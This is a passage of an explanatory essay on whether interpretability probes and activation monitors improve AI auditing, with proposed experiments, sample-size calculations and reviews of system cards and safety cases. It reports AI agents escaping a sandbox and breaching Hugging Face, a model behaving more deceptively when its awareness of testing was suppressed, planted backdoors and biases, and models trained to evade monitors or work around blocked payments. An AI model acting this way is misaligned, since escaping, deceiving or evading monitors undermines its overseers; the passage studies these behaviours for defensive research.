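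Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to investigate with these tools because narrow training leaves unusual concepts in the activations. If regulation keeps showing up in a model's activations when nobody has mentioned it, the investigator knows what to ask about. A natural behaviour often comes from a detail of the prompt, which the investigator can already read.

Some researchers defend internal tools as a source of hypotheses that people can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, both models included the right cause in their first three guesses at least 60 per cent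 of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, a tool's suggestion is worth less if a language model can produce it from a description of the behaviour alone.

### How the planting method changes the result

Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms". Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model and distort evaluations of the internal tools tested on it. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. The originals had kept only 86 per cent of the base model's score for conversation, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the base model's. Retraining largely fixed both problems.

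It also affected what one internal tool, the logit lens, could find. The tool improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most, so some of its poor results in *Pando* may be due to damage to the models. In another collection of 19 small models, general knowledge and the success of the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76.

Wang and colleagues then planted three medical biases in Llama-3.1-8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, recommending aggressive treatment because the patient is young, and recommending low doses because the patient is Asian. They kept 163 versions that reliably showed a bias. An investigator saw ten biased answers from a model, questioned it, and described the bias. A judge then scored the description from 1 to 5. All three internal tools raised the score for racial bias, but steering towards honesty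 lowered the score for age bias by 0.21 points. Without internal tools, the investigator did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

One of the three tools was the Jacobian lens of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The logit lens reads an earlier layer as if it represented things in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier activations into the terms of the last layer. Leaving out some scaling, the scores it gives to the words in the vocabulary are

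$$W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell,\qquad \bar J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ is the activation at the last layer, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ turns activations into word scores. The matrix $\bar J_\ell$ records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer on average. Like the gradients in *Pando*, the lens therefore takes account of what later layers do with the information.

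On one medical question, the lens produced the words "Asian", "minimal" and "minimizing" for a racially biased model. These words showed both the trigger and its effect, but did not prove that one caused the other. For a second model that gave the same biased answer, the lens showed only the trigger. That model had lower medical accuracy, and the lens generally revealed more about the more accurate racially biased models. Among the gender-biased models, however, it revealed less about those that had kept more of their ability to converse.

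These results are correlations, so they don't prove that the damage caused the differences, but they are a good reason not to trust a ranking of tools based on only one way of planting behaviours. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging a trained model's weights with the original's. For one model with an age bias, an average made up of 80 per cent trained weights and 20 per cent original weights left the bias about as frequent and made the model otherwise more like the original.

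### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. Anthropic has used internal tools in the testing for several of its cards. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another) as practical tools.

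For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used an automated system to flag training transcripts with unusually strong activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that model's card, also reports that using emotion vectors to steer the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones reduced them. Observing the model's behaviour alone would probably not have revealed this surprising effect.

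Other internal evidence in the card is weaker. Anthropic trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. It acknowledged that this version might invent things, but treated a concept as solid evidence if it came up consistently across positions. Neighbouring positions share most of their context, so the same mistaken description could easily recur across them.

The clearest case of internal evidence changing a finding concerns a model's awareness that it is being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, as it had done earlier with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.7 then behaved more deceptively, and the increase was larger than in any earlier generation. Ordinary tests had evidently made the model look better than it was. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but still released the model.

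Elsewhere, internal evidence has mostly supported what the developers already believed, or raised questions they couldn't settle. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using internal tools to look for unspoken awareness of testing, unspoken negative emotions and reasoning about the grader. Nobody knows the right answers in these cases, and the cards hedge most of the examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low risk. So any internal evidence behind that conclusion agreed with the earlier one.

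Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI advises readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring. These limits of behavioural evidence are a good reason to want another source of evidence, but they do not show that internal tools can provide it.

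### When behaviour reveals little

Defenders of internal tools can reply that the games test the tools where they are least needed, on models whose faults an investigator can find by reading their responses. The tools might still be essential for a model that behaves well whenever anyone is checking.

*Pando* gives this reply some support. Asking the model beat relevance patching by 2.4 points when the model's explanations were true, but relevance patching won by 5.6 points when they were false. Even then, the ten decisions were genuine, so the investigator still had accurate evidence of what the model did.

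*AuditBench* suggests the opposite, since white-box tools did worst on the models trained most strongly against confession. But those models had learned only to avoid admitting the behaviour. They still showed it, and an investigator could find it by creating the right situation. The other two studies are even further from the hard case. Karvonen and colleagues investigated behaviours that occurred in at least 30 per cent of responses, and the investigator in the medical tests began with ten examples of the bias. The game with deliberately underperforming models came closer. Behavioural tests failed there, but that doesn't show that internal tools would have succeeded.

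Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on easy questions is a bad sign for harder ones. This is reasonable where the harder question is also about which detail of a prompt caused a behaviour. It is less convincing where the question is whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, because that awareness may add to the activations a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. Such a concept would stand out as many planted behaviours do, and the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 suggest that researchers can sometimes find it and act on it.

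A payment model that defrauds only one supplier would be a harder case, because its activations on ordinary payments might contain no trace of the fraud. If the auditor happened to test that supplier, the fraud would show in the model's behaviour too, and the internal tool would add little. But once the model is in use, the real supplier triggers the fraud without anyone having to guess its name, and a live probe can read the activations before the payment goes out. None of these auditing games tests a probe in that role.

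## What tests would settle the question?

Many studies show that researchers can read or change something inside a model, but few compare the result fairly with a simpler method's. Five kinds of test could make that comparison, covering early prediction, intervention, use in the field, audits, and transfer to other models.

### Early prediction against cheaper rivals

To test early prediction, researchers would save a model's partial outputs at several points, such as after 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the run, and use a probe to predict a feature of the finished output from each. They would compare the probe with a model that reads only the prompt, a model that reads the partial text or the decoded preview of a picture, and a classifier applied to short continuations resampled from the same point. The model that reads the text or preview should be trained on the same labelled runs as the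 probe, which has seldom been the case in comparisons so far. The test prompts should be new to all four methods.

Researchers can measure each forecaster's error by log loss $L$, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Some error is unavoidable if the model still has random draws to make. For text, researchers can estimate that minimum, $L_{\min}$, by finishing each partial output about 100 times. The probe's contribution is then

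$$G=\frac{L_{\text{rivals}}-L_{\text{rivals+probe}}}{L_{\text{rivals}}-L_{\min}}.$$

If the rivals together have an error of 0.60 and the minimum possible error is 0.40, then a probe that cuts the error to 0.50 when added to them has supplied half of the information they lacked.

A $G$ clearly above zero while there is still time to act would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if $G$ falls to zero once the rival methods have had the same training, or rises only when it is too late to act. A probe that only ties with resampling would still be useful because it takes almost no compute to run. Resampling ten continuations of 50 tokens each means generating 500 extra tokens, and a probability estimated from ten samples can easily be off by 0.16.

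*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking? (2025)* addresses part of this question. Its probes predict whether a reasoning model's final response will be safe while the model is still writing its chain of thought, and the result held across several model families and safety benchmarks.

### Intervention at random times and places

To test steering, researchers would use their readings to pick a step and place for an edit, then make comparable edits at 19 random combinations of step and place. If the choice made no difference, the edit they picked would have a 1 in 20 chance of working best. Some of the alternatives should change only the place, and others only the step, to show which of the two matters.

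Each edit has to suit the place where it acts, or the comparison will be unfair to the random places. The researchers should also adjust each edit's strength until all the edits do equal damage, measured by lost fluency, changes in unrelated attributes, and correct answers that become wrong. They can then compare how often each edit produces the chosen property. If the recommended combination did so clearly more often, that would support the claim that knowing when and where a model commits makes it easier to control. If random steps worked as well as the recommended ones, the timing would be irrelevant, however well the edit worked.

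*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is an existing benchmark for the "where" half of this test. It sets four tasks for five language models and scores methods on two tracks. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, this track measures how faithfully the selected parts reproduce the model's behaviour, averaged over selections of different sizes.

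The other track tests methods for finding where a model holds a particular variable. For example, a model adding 27 and 15 might represent whether to carry a 1. If a method has found that variable, replacing its value with the one from 22 plus 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score depends on whether the behaviour changes as predicted, so a probe that only reads the variable would not be enough.

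On this track, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions whose values can be swapped in this way. Entrants in the later competition improved substantially on earlier results by using non-linear methods. The benchmark can therefore separate good methods from bad ones, but neither score measures when a model commits during generation or what an intervention does to the rest of a long output.

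### Harms averted per false alarm

A laboratory score can't show how much harm a monitor prevents, because that also depends on how often harm occurs and what other safeguards catch. In a field test, a company would run a probe on real work alongside its existing safeguards and calculate

$$R=\frac{\text{harms stopped only because of the probe}}{\text{false alarms added by the probe}}.$$

Suppose the probe flags 400 tasks in six months, and 12 of them are harmful. The company continues those 12 in a simulated copy of its systems and finds that another safeguard would have stopped nine in time. The probe has then averted three harms and raised 388 false alarms, or about 129 false alarms for each harm averted. If each false alarm costs £50 to investigate, the probe is worth having when the average harm costs more than about £6,500. The probe fails the test if other safeguards would have stopped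 all 12 harmful tasks in time.

The company also has to look for harms that nobody flagged. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system in which activation probes screen an agent's activity before a model reviews it, an investigative agent examines suspicious cases, and people respond to the most serious. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes pass as harmless.

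Even that sample would seldom include a rare harm that the probes missed. If one task in 10,000 is harmful and the probes miss 10 per cent of those, a million tasks contain ten missed harms. The sample would include one missed harm per two million tasks on average, so the company would need about six million tasks for a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one.

OpenAI has tested the system on a real incident. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, the monitors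 flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

The replay is encouraging evidence that monitoring can be fast enough, although nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish. It is much weaker evidence that reading activations helps, because it tested the whole system. The September escape happened during a training run, and NDTV Profit reports that major reinforcement learning runs bypass the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the probes probably didn't contribute to that alert. OpenAI could measure how much the probes contribute by rerunning the replay without them.

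### Equal audits of behaviours nobody planted

A fair audit would ask two groups of investigators to explain odd behaviours that arose during ordinary training and whose causes researchers had confirmed by editing prompts. Both groups would have the same total budget for computing and time and could choose their own prompts, but only one could use tools for inspecting the model's internals. A third group could receive the tools' output from an unrelated model, since any extra material might make investigators think harder. An audit would succeed if the investigator's explanation correctly predicted new cases.

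If the success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of audits needed in each arm is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of mistaking chance for a difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 35 per cent success rate from a 45 per cent one takes about 370 audits in each arm.

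Those audits have to be independent, but repeated audits of the same behaviour are not. If each behaviour were audited 16 times and the results for the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.3, each arm would need 5.5 times as many audits, or about 2,050 across 128 behaviours. Using the same behaviours in both arms would reduce this number, because differences in difficulty would partly cancel out.

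A rise from 35 to 45 per cent would be good evidence for internal tools. A tie would be harder to interpret, because even with 370 independent audits per arm, the true gain could still be as large as about 7 percentage points. Ruling out a gain of 5 points would take at least 700 audits per arm.

### New versions and models that hide

A company that updates its agent every few months needs to know whether an old probe still works. Researchers would test this by applying the old probe, with its threshold unchanged, to the next version of the agent. They would compare it with a probe retrained on that version and with an unchanged monitor that reads text. They would measure both the share of harmful cases caught and the false-alarm rate, because either could change without the other. If the old probe failed but the retrained one worked, the method would still be usable, as long as the company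 could collect new labelled examples before each release.

Researchers could test whether internal monitoring detects concealment by putting a model under increasing pressure to hide its intentions. They could first tell it to hide them, then reward it for evading a text monitor, and finally reward it for evading a probe. In the last case, they should judge the result with other probes not used in training, since the model may have learned only to avoid one direction in its activations. The case for internal monitoring would be strongest if those probes still worked after the text monitor had failed. If both failed together, that would count against internal monitoring.

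Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* describes an easier version of this test. Researchers built a detector from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector almost perfectly separated the coding questions that triggered insecure code from those that didn't. But the researchers had planted this behaviour, and a model with a reason to evade the detector might not produce such a clear signal.

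### A full test of one claim

Experimenters could test whether reading an agent's activations lets an overseer stop a harmful action in time. They could run the agent in a simulated company, where it makes payments, sends emails and manages files. Before any irreversible action, the software would pause for up to two seconds while a monitor decided whether to hold the action. The experimenters would know what each user had authorised, so they could label harmful actions without relying on the monitors.

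Some tasks would contain instructions planted by an attacker. Others would tempt the agent to exceed its authority. For example, testers might leave another department's password in a file when the proper procedure is slow. They would not train the agent to misbehave. They should report the results for attacks and temptations separately, because the agent may be following orders when attacked and taking its own shortcut when tempted.

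Three monitors would score the same recorded runs: one that reads the prompt, reasoning and tool calls, one that reads activations, and one that combines the two. All three would learn from the same examples and have the same two-second limit. The activation monitor should use a strong probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats a simple linear probe as the baseline and examines ways to improve it with extra computation, including "prompted probing", which adds a prompt about the monitoring task.

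Each monitor should raise false alarms on fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 independent harmless tasks without a false alarm, because $0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$. If there is one false alarm, it takes about 4,740 tasks.

These tasks must be separate from the ones used to set the threshold. Suppose the experimenters set the threshold at the highest score among 3,000 harmless tasks and then test the monitor on 3,000 new ones. The highest of all 6,000 scores is equally likely to be in either set, so the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Using 27,000 tasks to set the threshold cuts that chance to 10 per cent.

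For harmful runs, the main comparison is between the text monitor and the combined one. Let $b$ be the share of harmful runs that only the combined monitor catches and $c$ the share that only the text monitor catches. Because both score the same runs, the number needed is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

Suppose the text monitor catches 70 per cent and the combined monitor 80 per cent, with $b=0.18$ and $c=0.08$. The combined monitor can miss some cases that the text monitor catches, because it must meet the same false-alarm limit. The formula gives about 200 runs. Testing each monitor on separate runs would take about 290 runs per monitor.

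| Part of the test | Number of cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks for setting thresholds | 27,000 | Leave a 10% risk of a false alarm in the next row |
| New harmless tasks | 3,000 | Put the false-alarm rate below 0.1% |
| Harmful runs after planted instructions | 200 | Detect a rise from 70% to 80% caught |
| Harmful runs after temptation | 200 | The same, for the agent's own shortcuts |
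| Next version of the agent | 3,000 harmless, 400 harmful | Check the frozen monitors |

The harmful runs would probably be the hardest to collect. If the agent takes the tempting but harmful option in 2 per cent of attempts, collecting 200 harmful runs would take about 10,000 attempts. These figures exclude the labelled examples needed to train the monitors.

Even when an alarm comes before the action, the overseer may not be able to prevent the harm. An agent that finds a payment blocked might split it into smaller ones or ask a colleague to send it. For the final stage, the experimenters would therefore restore each harmful run to a point shortly before the action, connect each monitor in turn, and let the agent continue for another 50 actions. They would judge each monitor by how often the harm still happens.

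The claim would pass if the combined monitor met the false-alarm limit and prevented clearly more harm than the text monitor. If both prevented the same amount, the activations would have added nothing to the text. A probe that only matched the text monitor could still replace it and use much less computing. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues might replace language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in this way, since they performed about as well. The saving could be considerable, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing.

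Even with a monitor that passed, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct if one real task in 10,000 were harmful. That may be acceptable if an alarm briefly delays a payment, but not if it closes a customer's account.

### What safety cases and auditors would require

Results like these could become evidence in a developer's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as covering deployment in a given context, so results from a simulated company would not automatically apply to a real one. In 2024, UK AISI, the British government's AI safety body, sketched two ways interpretability could support such a case. Developers could use it to detect misalignment, with a red team (people who try to defeat the detector) or other evidence to support its accuracy, or to remove the misalignment. Both uses need other tests to support the internal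 reading.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards. Developers would monitor agents live with high recall, catching nearly all misaligned actions. The most urgent alerts would summon a person and automatically pause the run. Developers would also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records, and stop automated graders from seeing the chain of thought so that training doesn't teach models to disguise it. The guidelines cover reinforcement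 learning but not deployment.

None of the safeguards in that list specifically requires reading activations, so a developer could try to implement them by reading text alone. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi adds that the guidelines include worst-case stress tests, which would fit the transfer test, and backtesting, which would fit the replay of past incidents. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would still fall short of a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count attempted misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. A field test should do the same, because otherwise good containment would make the agent itself look safer than it is.

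OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. It describes monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Under that definition, developers could use a text monitor's failures to decide where they most need evidence from activations.

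*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes giving internal evidence a formal place in audits. Unalterable logs would link a model's decisions to the parts of the network that produced them. Certifiers would repeat standard interventions on each new version to check that those parts still behaved the same way, and insurers could use the results to assess risk.

Sengupta and colleagues admit that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at scale, and they warn against "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. A new version of a model could also keep the old circuit but acquire another route to the same harmful behaviour. Certifiers who checked the circuit would miss this change unless they also tested the model's behaviour.

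### What is feasible now

Researchers can already run the prediction and intervention tests on open models, and most of the computation would go to repeated generation. They can also test whether probes transfer between successive versions of an open model. The simulated company is feasible too, at least with planted instructions, although a capable agent may behave better than usual if it recognises the simulation.

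Researchers can audit models for minor oddities that were not deliberately planted, such as misreading a function because of its parameter names. But nobody has a collection of a hundred or more serious, naturally occurring faults with confirmed causes. Companies may have recordings of some such faults, as OpenAI does of the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders would need the activations or the model itself to test a probe on them.

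Field tests depend on the same access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from the reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Assessors with this access could try switching the probes off in a replay, but four months may be too short to observe many rare harms.

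Existing deployments provide little evidence about models that conceal their aims. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that the probes described by Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026 target misuse by people and don't address the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade a probe. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues list evaluation, generalisability, adversarial robustness and the fidelity of proxies among the open problems in interpretability.

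The proxy problem is most serious for concealment. Testing a probe on a model trained to hide can show that the probe is unreliable, but a probe that passes may still miss kinds of hiding that researchers didn't think to produce.
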